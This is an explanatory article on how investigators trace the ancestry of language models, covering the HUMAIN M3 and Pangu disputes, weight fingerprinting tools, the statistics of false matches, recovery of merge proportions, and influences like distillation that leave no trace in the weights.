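HUMAIN is an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. In early September 2026, a post on X promoted its new Arabic-language model, HUMAIN M3, as "100%" Saudi. The claim was somewhat plausible because HUMAIN had released a smaller model in 2025 that it described as trained from scratch in the country. But commenters noticed that the new model had 428 billion total parameters and 23 billion active parameters, the same as MiniMax M3, which the Chinese company MiniMax had released in June. The similarity between the names was also suspicious.

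Sultan Alfaifi, who made the post, then acknowledged that the model was built on MiniMax's. Reports disagree about whether the company made the original claim. 虎嗅网 describes it as an official HUMAIN claim, while 凤凰网's *惊天大瓜！中东土豪发纯血大模型，背后底座竟是MiniMax？* (2026) attributes it to a Saudi internet user.

HUMAIN formally announced the model on 3 September in a press release with "Developed by MiniMax" in its headline (HUMAIN, 2026). According to the release, which GDN Online carried, HUMAIN commissioned the model and MiniMax delivered it after further training on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. Commenters had identified the parent first, but probably only slightly before HUMAIN would have named it anyway. Any failure to disclose was confined to the early promotion, and how far HUMAIN was responsible for it depends on who made the claim.

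There is no sign of a license breach. NVIDIA's *minimaxai / minimax-m3* (2026) lists the parent's license as non-commercial, so a business would normally need MiniMax's permission to sell a derived model. But MiniMax made this derived model itself, and HUMAIN planned to release the weights under MiniMax's community license.

The matching parameter counts turned out to be a reliable clue, but weaker evidence than Rakuten's configuration file. Two models can have the same published total even if their layers differ in dimensions or weights. Alfaifi's acknowledgment and the press release establish the relation.

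### What outsiders can examine

Outsiders were the first to identify the parent model in all three disputes, without the help of any mandatory disclosure. Hugging Face has a field for the parent, but Rakuten could publish its model without naming DeepSeek on the card. Composer 2 and HUMAIN M3 launched as hosted services, with no downloadable weights and no need for a model card on a hub.

Hosting also gives a company much more control over the clues. Rakuten had to publish accurate layer sizes for its model to run, and those would have pointed to DeepSeek even if Rakuten had changed the architecture name. Cursor could have given its model any identifier without affecting how the model worked, and HUMAIN could have withheld the parameter counts. A company that took these precautions would leave outsiders with little except the model's behavior and perhaps its token counts, and they could not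 compare the weights without the file. Known cases are therefore a poor guide to how many hosted models have undeclared parents.

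## Recovering undeclared parents from the weights

Anyone can test whether two models share ancestry if the weights of both are public. Unlike matching configuration files, matching weights are extremely unlikely to arise independently, so the test can connect Q to its family even though the stranger declared no parent. To make the test practical on a large scale, a program can take a compact set of measurements, called a weight fingerprint, from each model once and then compare it with those of many others.

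### Why a parent's weights stay recognizable

Training from scratch normally starts with random weights. A huge number of sets of weights would work about equally well, and chance largely determines which one the training reaches. Even the same data does not lead to the same weights. Ritch compared two training runs of Pythia-410M, a small research model, that started from the same weights and used nearly the same text. The distance between the runs grew from 0 to 0.38 after 512 steps and to 1.55 by the end, compared with about 1.57 between unrelated models.

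Fine-tuning moves the weights much less. The weight tables of Qwen3-1.7B typically differ from those of its base model by 9.4% of their overall size, by Ritch's measurements. A common way to express this is cosine similarity, which treats the weights of each model as one long list of numbers, u and v:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² · √Σvᵢ²)

The cosine is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A change of 9.4% in a random direction leaves a cosine of about 0.996. Two unrelated lists of half a million weights typically have a cosine of about 0.001, positive or negative, by chance, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

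In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) tested a refined version of this comparison on Meta's Llama-2-7B. They multiplied each block's input and output weight matrices together, subtracted a component that independently trained models also have, and took the cosine similarity of the remainders. Two ordinary fine-tunes, Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B, scored 0.995 and 0.996. Seven models with the same architecture that other developers had trained independently scored at most 0.0004.

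Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 much further on program code, scored 0.336, still far above the unrelated models. But the score shows that long enough training gradually erases the resemblance. In nine cases of such continued pretraining, Ritch found a median distance of 1.44 from the parent, not far from the value for unrelated models. A clear match is therefore strong evidence of shared ancestry, stronger than the lack of a match is as evidence against it.

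### Four signals

Cosine similarity works only if the two models have tables of the same size with the weights in the same order, so investigators combine it with other measurements that tolerate different changes. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) uses four measurements.

| Signal | What it measures | What it survives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of sampled weights | Whether individual weights match, position by position | Ordinary fine-tuning and, after conversion, rounding | Needs tables of the same size and order |
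| Spread of attention weights | How widely the weights vary in each layer | Continued pretraining and adapters added into the weights | Unrelated models often look similar |
| Normalization vectors | The factors that rescale numbers between layers | Heavy further training | Contain few numbers, which usually start at the same value in every model |
| Singular values | How strongly each table stretches its inputs in different directions | Reordering or rotating a table | Ignore much of what distinguishes one table from another |

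The second signal comes from the attention part of a model, which determines how much each piece of text influences the others. A program calculates the standard deviation of each attention weight matrix in every layer and plots the results from the first layer to the last. It then rescales the curves of two models and calculates their correlation, which is 1 if the curves have the same shape. Because each matrix is reduced to one number, this method can compare models of different widths. But many unrelated models have similar curves, and *Who Built This Model?* (2026) criticizes weight-based methods in general because they tend to reduce complex information to coarse summary statistics.

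Normalization vectors are short lists of factors that keep the numbers inside a model within a manageable range. They are small enough to read in full, and fine-tuning barely changes them. Singular values are useful because they stay the same when harmless software reorders a model's weights. For example, the program that converts Llama-type models to GGUF, a popular format for running models at home, reorders some attention weights. Unless the investigator reversed this, the cosine similarity between those weights and the parent's would drop sharply.

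Singular values are less reliable alone. Thakur and Khoury compared several methods on 45 pairs of small language models using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair looks more alike than a randomly chosen unrelated one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Plain cosine similarity scored 1.00 and singular values 0.73. Cosine similarity does worse when the models have different shapes. On a benchmark of 150 pairs that included pruned and enlarged models, Ritch reports 0.86 for cosine similarity and 0.991 for Spanner, the distance measure that can compare models of different sizes. A rival method, AWM, scored 1.000, but its developers had assembled the benchmark.

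No combination of these signals detects distillation, and someone who deliberately disguises a model can defeat fingerprints that survive ordinary changes.

### How modelDNA checks a model

modelDNA is a free program that takes the name of a model on Hugging Face and looks for its ancestors. It does not need a graphics processor or a full download.

The program begins by reading the header of each weight file, which lists the tables and where each one is stored. From every table it then samples 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights, about half a million in all. The block positions are pseudorandom and depend only on the table's role, layer and size and on a fixed seed. Two models with the same dimensions are therefore sampled at the same positions and can be compared directly. For a model with 7 billion weights, it downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes and finishes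 in around two minutes.

Next it compares the fingerprint with those of 37 well-known foundation models, including several that share a design but have no common ancestry. If the number of layers differs, the program does not use the layer-by-layer signals, because a low score would then say nothing about independence. Otherwise it averages each of the four signals over the whole model and combines the averages, x₁ to x₄, into a probability:

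p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄))

Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the coefficients b to artificial examples with known ancestry and kept b₁ through b₄ non-negative, so greater similarity can never lower the probability. Where the program can't calculate a signal, it substitutes its average for unrelated models.

Only a probability of at least 0.90 counts as a match. Between 0.50 and 0.90, the program reports that the evidence is suggestive but unresolved. It also does not choose between two closely related candidates whose probabilities are within 0.03 of each other, as can happen with versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral-7B. These rules are cautious because Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed relation. The program describes even a positive result as "statistically consistent with derivation".

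They tested it on 15 real models whose developers had documented the parentage. Thirteen counted toward the score, and the program ranked the right parent first for all of them. It made no false match in 107 pairs of unrelated models. The least certain true match had a probability of 0.94, and the highest-scoring unrelated pair had 0.66. (Bin Adil and Aamir describe the range from 0.50 to 0.90 as empty in this test, which is inconsistent with that second figure.)

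The two models left out of the score show where the method stops working. One was SOLAR-10.7B, which its developers made by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The program reported the mismatch and found no parent. The other was a copy in GPTQ, a 4-bit format that packs several weights together, and the program cannot unpack them. The program gave no verdict on this copy, although the true parent still ranked first on the signals it could calculate.

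The result was much better for a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B in GGUF, which the program can read. After the program converted the sampled weights back to ordinary numbers and restored their original order, the copy had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with its parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. Rounding to 4 bits therefore does very little to hide a model's origin if the program can read the format. However, it changes the cosine similarity about as much as light fine-tuning does, so the program may label a quantized copy as a fine-tune.

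### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco, the US networking company, has released a similar tool for businesses that want to check the models they use. Its Model Provenance Kit can compare two models or search for one model's relatives in a database of about 150 base models. It compares the models' configurations first. If the result is inconclusive, it calculates five signals from the weights, including the cosine similarity between the models' weights, the similarity of their normalization layers and the similarity in the pattern of distances between token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text). The kit also measures how similar the tokenizers are, but leaves this out of the score because unrelated models often use the same tokenizer.

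In Cisco's test of 111 model pairs, about half of them related, the kit got four wrong. All four involved drastic changes, such as cutting a 12-layer model to 4 layers or rebuilding the vocabulary. The kit found every ordinary fine-tune and quantized copy, including those another organization had released under a new name. It also correctly separated Llama-2 from OpenLLaMA, an independent model with the same design.

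The first stage is the weak point. Cisco says the kit can confidently classify two models as related if their architecture specifications are identical, but it rightly says in the same announcement that a configuration file can't show whether a developer copied the weights. The kit evidently sends at least some of these pairs to the second stage, but anyone who intends to accuse a developer should check that the result came from the weights.

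### How often a search would accuse the wrong model

The test found no errors in 107 pairs, but a tool with a modest error rate could easily have had the same result. If the true error rate were e, the chance of seeing no errors in 107 independent pairs would be (1 − e)^107. This falls to 5% when e is about 2.8%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the test rules out only error rates above 2.8%.

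In fact it rules out less, because the pairs reuse the same 13 test models and 8 candidate parents and so are not independent. A candidate that happened to resemble other developers' models would affect many pairs at once. Thakur and Khoury likewise note that the effective sample size for their own method depends on the number of independent root models, not the number of pairs. With their seven unrelated models, the method formally guarantees only that another unrelated model would outscore all seven at most one time in eight.

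Searching a database also increases the risk of error, because a model with no true ancestor there can be wrongly matched to any of the candidates. If each comparison has a false-match probability of e and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match among k candidates is 1 − (1 − e)^k.

| False matches per pair | 8 candidates | 37 candidates | 150 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
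| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% | 14% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 31% | 78% |
| 2.8% | 20% | 65% | 99% |

Bin Adil and Aamir tested each model against 8 candidates, but a normal search uses all 37. With an error rate of 1% per pair, which their test can't rule out, 31% of unrelated models would get at least one false match. Reducing that figure to 1% would require an error rate below 0.03% per pair, and demonstrating this would take about 11,000 independent pairs without an error. If errors clustered in a few models, fewer models would get a false match, but those models might get several.

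The share of accusations that are wrong also depends on how many of the models are derived. Of the 201 popular text models without a declared parent in the audit by Chen and colleagues, 79 were derived and 122 were not. At an error rate of 1% per pair, a search against 37 candidates would wrongly match about 38 of the 122. Even if it found the right parent for all 79 derived models, about a third of its matches would be false. For the same reason, a probability of 0.90 from modelDNA doesn't mean that nine in ten such matches are correct. Bin Adil and Aamir themselves say the program's rankings are more trustworthy than its exact probabilities.

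The 2.8% is the highest error rate the test allows, not an estimate of how often such tools are wrong. Counting errors also ignores how far apart the scores were. When two models have the same shape, a cosine of 0.99 is practically impossible to get by chance. False matches are more likely when the program can't calculate the cosine and relies on coarse signals such as the spread of the weights. An investigator should treat a match from a search as a lead, look at the individual signals, and compare the full weights where possible.

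### Pangu and Qwen

The most public dispute over a weight fingerprint depended on one of the coarse signals. On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights. On 4 July an anonymous account called HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) on GitHub. The paper reported a correlation of 0.927 between the attention-weight curves of Pangu and those of Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, and suggested that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's. Zhang (2025) reports that the author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

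Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab did say it had referred to other open-source code, but a lab can use others' code and still train new weights. The analysis then disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy still available.

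A correlation of 0.927 is weaker evidence of shared lineage than it would be if unrelated models scored near 0 on this signal. Bin Adil and Aamir give a range of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs in the HonestAGI analysis, and above 0.9 for derived ones. Models trained separately can have similar curves because early, middle and late layers each do broadly similar work across language models. By comparison, a cosine of even 0.3 between individual weights would be very hard to explain without a common ancestor.

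A correlation of 0.927 is still high against that range, and it was a good reason to investigate. But the range came from only 14 models, eight of them from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 series, so HonestAGI's analysis could not show how often an unrelated pair exceeds 0.9. Pangu also had 13 potential matches, and the highest of 13 scores tends to be higher than a typical one. The two models' different sizes ruled out a simple comparison of all their weights. The published correlation therefore supports suspicion, but it isn't enough to conclude that Huawei copied Qwen.

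Background rates can matter just as much when the ancestry is certain. NVIDIA states that it built some of its Nemotron models from Qwen weights. In a study with VAIL, which fingerprints models by their behavior, Cisco used its kit to find these models' nearest neighbors in a catalog of 184. Qwen models made up 20.9% of the neighbors, a figure that means little until it is compared with their 12.0% share of the catalog. They appeared 1.74 times as often as that share would predict. This is a statistical trace of the ancestry, but nearly four in five neighbors were not Qwen models, so taking the nearest neighbor to be the parent would often have been wrong.

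Other disputes have been easier to resolve. Bin Adil and Aamir cite Llama3-V, a 2024 model that turned out to be largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. They point out that such investigations have depended on someone with the right skills happening to have time for them.

### Working out which model came first

A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it cannot resolve a dispute in which two developers accuse each other of copying.

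The first method to recover entire family trees from weights was MoTHer, which *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* introduced. It links the models whose weights are closest, since a fine-tune is usually closer to its parent than to its siblings. To find the direction, it measures how many extreme values the weights contain, using a statistic called kurtosis:

kurtosis = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

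Here w is a weight, μ is the mean and E stands for an average. In the models studied, general training increased the number of extreme weights and specialized fine-tuning reduced it. So if both models are at the fine-tuning stage, the one with the higher kurtosis is probably the parent. An algorithm then finds the tree that best fits both the distances and the directions. Horwitz and colleagues later applied similar ideas to the whole hub in their Model Atlas.

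MoTHer worked well on image models. It got 94% of the links right, including their direction, in a set of 105 full fine-tunes from five roots, and 79% in a deeper tree of 121 models. But the user has to specify whether each model underwent general or specialized training, and the rule about extreme weights does not work as well on language models. When *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 176 language models in 16 families, it identified the root in only three families and the direction in 74.4% of parent-child pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

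Li and colleagues get better results by using a third model from the same family. Suppose that fine-tuning moved B and C equally far from A, in unrelated directions. From A, the directions to B and C are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. From B, the directions to A and C are only 45 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.71, because the direction from B to C points partly toward A. Of A and B, the one with the lower cosine is therefore probably the parent. In real families, the average cosine was 0.02 from the parent and 0.55 from the child.

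With one witness, this method got the direction right for 95.3% of pairs, and averaging over all available witnesses raised a closely related measure of accuracy to 99.4%. It can fail if the witness changed much more than the child did, or if both changed in similar ways. More precisely, it works when ρ < λ/2, where ρ is the cosine between the two changes and λ is the size of the child's change divided by the size of the witness's. The main limitation is that the investigator must already know which models belong to the family. Li and colleagues took the correct answers from declarations on the hub, and most of their pairs linked a root directly to a descendant. The method was less accurate, at 82.4%, at distinguishing parents from siblings, and that distinction matters more in a long chain.

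*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to distinguish a model's parent from its grandparent. The method uses the difference in weights between the child and a suspected parent to construct an artificial third model that represents what fine-tuning changed. It then gives all three models the same questions and checks whether the answers of the child and the artificial model together account for the suspected parent's. In tests on image classifiers, true parents typically scored 0.83 to 0.88 and grandparents 0.54 to 0.57, while unrelated models mostly scored below 0.20.

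For two families of language models, the method found 97% and 99% of true relations and falsely matched 2% and 1% of unrelated pairs. Those error rates would be far too high for searching dozens of candidates. The method must also be trained on pairs of models with known ancestry, and it needs the parent's starting weights or a substitute. It is better suited to a dispute in which a developer names one suspect and supplies the evidence.

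If the weights are not public, an investigator may still be able to obtain the probabilities that a model assigns to a given text. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method that uses these probabilities to identify a model's parent. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training examples, and its descendants inherit some of this increase. A child should therefore show each of its parent's increases, at least in part, plus one of its own. The main version of TRACE identified the right parent for 74% of models with the original training examples, but only 56% with similar examples. It also assumes that the investigator knows the root model and all the fine-tuning tasks, and it excludes merges.

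A footnote in the same paper is more encouraging for anyone who has the weights. In all the trees that Ogawa and colleagues built, linking the models with the closest weights recovered every parent-child link, though not its direction. If the root is known, the directions follow, because every link must lead away from it. These trees were small, with seven or nine models each and none missing. On a hub, where uploaders delete intermediate models, the nearest surviving relative may not be the parent.

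Ritch's results on real models are correspondingly less clear-cut. Finding that two models were related was evidently much easier than working out exactly how. Spanner recognized 82 of 83 known parent-child pairs as related, but the trees built from its distances correctly grouped only 35 of 49 families, or 40 with an algorithm that allows for merges. A method that compared the models' outputs grouped about half as many correctly.

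### Checking declared parents and finding Q's

The same comparisons can reveal errors in declarations. Ritch checked 101 parent labels on Hugging Face and found two models whose weights appeared unrelated to those of the named parent. This supports the finding by Chen and colleagues that about 97% of declarations were correct, without relying on developers' own documents. However, Ritch's models weren't a random sample, and pruning or replacing parts of a model can make a true parent look unrelated.

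Some declared parents were close relatives of a model that matched the weights better. One project listed Qwen3-1.7B as the parent of eight models, but their weights were about 100 times closer to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version without instruction training. An investigator who compared the eight models with their declared parent might attribute a difference in behavior to the project's fine-tuning when the base model already behaved that way.

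For Q, a search with modelDNA would probably identify A, if A is among the 37 reference models and Q is in a readable format. It could not name M, which is not in the database. The investigator would then have to collect A's known descendants from the hub and compare Q with each of them. At two minutes per model, 10,000 descendants would take about two weeks on one computer. Ritch estimates that Spanner could compare 1,000 models of 8 billion weights each with one another for $30, not counting the time to download them.

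M should have the highest cosine similarity with Q, even if the margin is tiny, because rounding lowers Q's similarity to every relative by about the same amount. The investigator could confirm the match by quantizing M again with the same software and settings. If the stranger used a standard tool, this might reproduce Q's weights exactly, which would be far more convincing than any similarity score. An exact match would leave little doubt that Q came from M rather than the reverse, since nobody can recover M's exact weights from the rounded ones.

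If M's creator has deleted it, the closest surviving matches will probably be B and C. Neither will match as well as a true parent should, and the investigator will have to work out whether Q descends from one of them or from a mixture of both.

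## Finding what went into a merge

If Q might be a mixture of B and C, an investigator needs to find out which models went into it and in what proportions. The easiest way is to read the merge recipe, the short file of instructions that the merging software followed. Without a recipe, the investigator can sometimes calculate the proportions from the weights.

### What a recipe records

People have made thousands of merged models with Arcee AI's *mergekit*, a free toolkit. To mix 60% of B with 40% of C, M's creator could give it this recipe:

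```
merge_method: linear
models:
- model: developer-b/B
  parameters:
    weight: 0.6
- model: developer-c/C
  parameters:
    weight: 0.4
dtype: bfloat16
```

The recipe includes the proportions, which the hub's metadata fields omit. It can also set different proportions for different layers and specify how to combine the parents' tokenizers. Anyone with the recipe and the right parent files can rerun the merge, even without a graphics processor, and check whether the result matches M.

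The main fields in the documentation don't include the parents' licenses, their training data or a checksum of their files. If B's developer has replaced B's weights since the merge, running the recipe again will produce a different model. The fields also don't include a random seed, which is needed to reproduce DARE's random deletions exactly. If a creator merges in stages but publishes only the last recipe, that recipe may name an intermediate model that nobody uploaded.

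Wang, Li and colleagues note in *MergePipe* (2026) that most merging software runs each merge as a one-off job and doesn't track lineage. They designed their own system mainly to make merging faster, but it also records each merge's parents, method and time, and keeps a hash (a kind of checksum) for each block of weights. An investigator could use the hashes to tell which version of B went into M. Such records are rare on hubs. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes how developers repeatedly fine-tune models and merge the results, usually without leaving a structured history that software could read.

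The model with 65 declared parents that Chen and colleagues found is BAHAMUTH-PURGED-3.2-1B, a small text generator merged from Llama 3.2 models. Another merge, LLaMa-3-CursedStock-v1.6-8B, has 52. If BAHAMUTH's 65 parents contributed equally, each would have a share of about 1.5%, but a list of names doesn't show whether they did. A quantized copy of BAHAMUTH also has 65 declared parents, presumably because its uploader copied the list instead of naming BAHAMUTH as the parent.

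### Why the weights still show the proportions

If every weight in M is 60% of B's plus 40% of C's, the same is true of any sample of those weights. The modelDNA program samples the same positions in all models of a given shape, so Bin Adil and Aamir can write the sample from a merge as

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₖxₖ

where y is the list of sampled weights from the merge, each x is the corresponding list from a candidate parent, and each α is that candidate's share. The program looks for the shares that make the squared differences between the two sides as small as possible, a standard calculation called least squares.

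This works because most merging methods are linear or nearly so. Slerp follows an arc, but fine-tunes of one root are usually so close together that the arc is almost a straight line. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) found that its models were so similar that mergekit's slerp reduced to ordinary averaging. Even for the two Qwen models about 0.29 radians apart, an equal slerp would differ from the average only by a 1% change in scale. The calculation therefore can't usually show whether someone used slerp or averaging.

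TIES and DARE are not linear for individual weights, because they drop some changes and keep others. Bin Adil and Aamir argue that these deviations worsen the fit but mostly average out over a large sample, so the estimated shares are still roughly right.

### The calculation for M

Suppose that each model has only three weights:

A = (2, 5, 3)

B = (3, 5, 3)

C = (2, 6, 3)

M = (2.6, 5.4, 3)

With these exact numbers, ordinary least squares correctly gives 0.6 of B, 0.4 of C and none of A. But real merges contain rounding errors and sometimes the effects of further training. Suppose these raised M's third weight from 3 to 3.3. The third weight is 3 in A, B and C, so it contains no information about the proportions. Yet ordinary least squares now finds a perfect fit with 0.8 of A, 0.4 of B and −0.1 of C.

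The answer changes so much because the candidates are nearly identical. A has a cosine similarity of 0.990 with B and 0.997 with C, so the calculation can swap a large amount of one for another to fit a small error. Models that people merge typically have cosine similarities of 0.99 or higher, and Bin Adil and Aamir describe the result of ordinary least squares on them as noise.

The shares in the bad answer add up to 1.1, which offers a way to rule it out. In a merge built from task vectors, the shares always add up to 1 if the root is included, because the root gets whatever the fine-tunes don't. Replacing A's share with 1 − β − γ, where β is B's share and γ is C's, turns the problem into

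M − A ≈ β(B − A) + γ(C − A)

The terms in brackets are task vectors. Fine-tuning runs on different data usually change the weights in nearly unrelated directions, so one task vector can't easily substitute for another. In the example, B − A is (1, 0, 0) and C − A is (0, 1, 0). The original M − A is (0.6, 0.4, 0), which gives β = 0.6, γ = 0.4 and a share of 1 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 0 for A. If M's third weight is 3.3, M − A becomes (0.6, 0.4, 0.3). The best shares are still 0.6 and 0.4, with an error of 0.3.

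Even if A's share is 0, M consists mostly of A's weights, as do B and C. The calculation shows only how M's creator combined the changes that B's and C's developers had made.

### Distinguishing a merge from a sibling

A close fit doesn't prove that a model is a merge, because almost any mixture of its relatives will resemble it. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore measure how much a mixture improves on the best single candidate:

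gain = 1 − (error of the best mixture / error of the best single candidate)

An exact merge has a gain near 1, and a merge that someone fine-tuned afterward has a gain of about 0.4. A sibling that isn't a merge still gets about 0.25, because adding an irrelevant second parent nearly always improves the fit a little. The program therefore labels a model a merge only if its gain is at least 0.30. A lower threshold would catch more real merges but would also mislabel ordinary fine-tunes as merges.

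To see how a sibling can reach 0.25, suppose D is a third fine-tune of A, and that B, C and D are all at a distance of 1 from A in unrelated directions. The squared distance from D to B or C is 2. The midpoint between B and C is closer to A, so its squared distance from D is only 1.5, an improvement of 25% even though D contains nothing from either model. With three unrelated siblings as candidates, the improvement would be 33%, which is above the threshold if the program measures error this way. Including A among the candidates solves the problem, because D is closer to A than to any mixture of the siblings.

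### Tests against published recipes

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on two merges with published recipes. NeuralPipe-7B-slerp combines two fine-tunes of Mistral in proportions that vary over its 32 layers, with opposite patterns for the attention weights and the MLP weights (the other large group in each layer). Overall, the method estimated 0.644 of one parent and 0.356 of the other, with a gain of 0.78. Fitting each layer separately gave proportions that correlated with the published curves at 0.999 for attention and 0.970 for the MLP. The largest error for attention was 0.048. The main deviation in the MLP curve was in the first layer, where the parents were almost identical and no method could have determined the proportions.

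The other test was harder. Monarch-7B is a merge of three related fine-tunes by a combination of DARE and TIES.

| Model | Published share | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| First parent | 0.36 | 0.371 |
| Second parent | 0.34 | 0.347 |
| Third parent | 0.30 | 0.291 |
| Shared root | 0 | −0.01 |

The estimated shares of all three parents were within 0.011 of the recipe, but the program labeled the case ambiguous. The gain was only 0.219, lower than a sibling that isn't a merge would typically get, because DARE's random deletions had added noise about as large as the changes from fine-tuning. Two parents' task vectors also had a correlation of 0.987, so the program warned that it could not reliably separate their shares. An investigator without the recipe would have had no good reason to trust the estimates, even though they were accurate.

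These results are impressive, but they come from only two recipes, neither of which is a plain TIES merge. The calculation may be less accurate for TIES if one parent changed much more than the other. In a TIES merge by Choudhary and colleagues, where one parent raised a weight and the other lowered it, the merge followed the parent with the larger task vector 73.5% of the time. The calculation would probably give that parent a share of more than half, even though the recipe gave both parents the same coefficient.

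### Where the calculation fails

The investigator has to supply the candidate parents. An ordinary modelDNA scan flags a likely merge only if the model matches two different families, and B and C both belong to A's family. Other fingerprinting methods can help the investigator list candidates. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), most of the methods tested found substantial similarity between a merged model, EvoLLM-JP-7B, and each of its three parents. But similarity doesn't show how much each parent contributed, and close relatives that weren't part of the merge could match too.

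If a parent is missing from the list, the calculation assigns its share to other models. Without C, the best fit for M is 0.6 of B and 0.4 of A, which looks like a weakened copy of B. Bin Adil and Aamir encountered the same problem with AlphaMonarch-7B, a descendant of Monarch-7B. When the candidates included Monarch and two decoys, the program correctly gave Monarch a share of 1.000. When they included AlphaMonarch's grandparents but not Monarch, one grandparent got 0.44. The program didn't call this a merge because the gain was low, but a reader could easily mistake the 0.44 for part of a recipe.

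The separate shares of closely related parents are hard to estimate. If B and C had the same task vector, 0.6 of B and 0.4 of C would fit exactly as well as 0.1 of B and 0.9 of C. The program warns the user when two task vectors have a correlation above 0.95. In such cases, it may be better to report only the parents' combined share.

Training after the merge lowers the gain because it adds changes that no mixture of the parents can reproduce. It can also distort the shares. If M's creator trained it further on data like B's and its first weight rose from 2.6 to 2.9, the calculation would give 0.9 of B, 0.4 of C and −0.3 of A. A negative share can be correct, though, because some people subtract a task vector to remove a behavior.

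Rounding also lowers the gain, which matters for Q. A 4-bit copy with a cosine similarity of 0.998 to the original contains rounding errors of about 6% of the weights' overall size. If B and C are light fine-tunes, those errors could be much larger than the differences between them, and the gain would fall below 0.30. The estimated shares should still be about right, because the errors largely cancel over half a million samples. An investigator might get a plausible estimate of 0.6 and 0.4 for Q but lack the evidence to call it a merge.

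The method doesn't work for merges that change the number of layers, such as those that stack layers from several models with mergekit's "passthrough" method, and modelDNA rejects them. If someone reorders layers without changing their number, modelDNA will compare the wrong layers with each other. Yet these merges could be easier to trace than ordinary ones, because the copied layers are unchanged. A program that compared each layer with every layer of the candidate models could find exact matches, provided nobody had trained or quantized the merged model afterward.

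### Why a share of the weights is not a share of responsibility

The calculated shares are coefficients applied to the parents' changes, which can differ greatly in size and effect. If M gives harmful answers and the calculation shows 60% of B and 40% of C, it doesn't follow that B is 60% responsible for those answers.

Choudhary and colleagues merged two fine-tunes of a small Gemma model in equal proportions. One could rate how harmful a medical prompt was, and the other refused harmful requests even when someone tried to trick it. They tried four merging methods.

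| Model | Correct harm ratings | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune for rating harm | 77.0% | 0.8% |
| Fine-tune for refusal | 0.8% | 88.0% |
| Equal merges | 0.6–12.9% | 81.1–85.3% |

The merges kept nearly all of one parent's behavior and almost none of the other's. The refusal model's task vector was four to five times as large as the other parent's in each layer, so equal coefficients gave it much more influence. Size was not the only cause, because three of the four methods still produced merges that rated at most 10.5% of prompts correctly after the researchers retrained the refusal model on far less data, which made its largest changes much rarer.

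The effect of one parent also depends on the others. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied adapters that were trained on bad medical advice and also made a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They mixed 60% of one such adapter with 40% of a harmless adapter, scaled to the same size. On a Qwen model, that 60% share preserved 37% of the harmful medical behavior but only 10% of the harmful behavior on other subjects.

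In an equal mix with the harmless adapter, only about 1% of the broader behavior remained. When the other adapter was instead trained on risky financial advice, which also caused the broader behavior, 95% remained. Zhou and Rodolà merged only adapters, so the exact figures may not apply to merges of full models, but Chen and colleagues also found that the risks of merged models were rarely close to the average of their parents' risks. An investigator can't clear C for its smaller share, or blame B for its larger one, without testing how both models behave.

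## Tracing influences that leave no mark in the weights

Comparing weights can reveal which models went into M and Q, but not which models shaped their training data. Suppose B's developer fine-tuned A on conversations written by T, a model that another company offers only as an online service. None of T's weights are in B, so even a perfect reconstruction of the family from A to Q would leave T out. The same would be true if T had only filtered the conversations.

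### How one model shapes another through data

Developers now use existing models at nearly every stage of making a new one. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) traces these uses through the public documents of several large projects, including Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super.

| What the other model does | Example |
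|---|---|
| Writes training data | Two Qwen models and a distilled DeepSeek model generated math problems and solutions for Nemotron |
| Rewrites existing text | Qwen3-30B-A3B rephrased web pages for an NVIDIA dataset |
| Extracts text from documents | The olmOCR system converted scientific PDFs for Olmo 3 |
| Filters data | A reward model derived from Llama 3 scored examples for SmolLM2 |
| Ranks answers | A reward model built on Qwen3-235B guided Nemotron's training |
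| Judges results | Qwen3-32B scored Olmo 3's answers to questions with no checkable solution |

Distillation copies no weights, so comparing weights would show B only as a slightly changed A, whether or not T wrote B's training data. Filtering is even harder to detect because it only removes documents, and people may have written all the text that remains. Adhikesaven and colleagues conclude that many of these influences are difficult or impossible to recover unless the developer discloses them.

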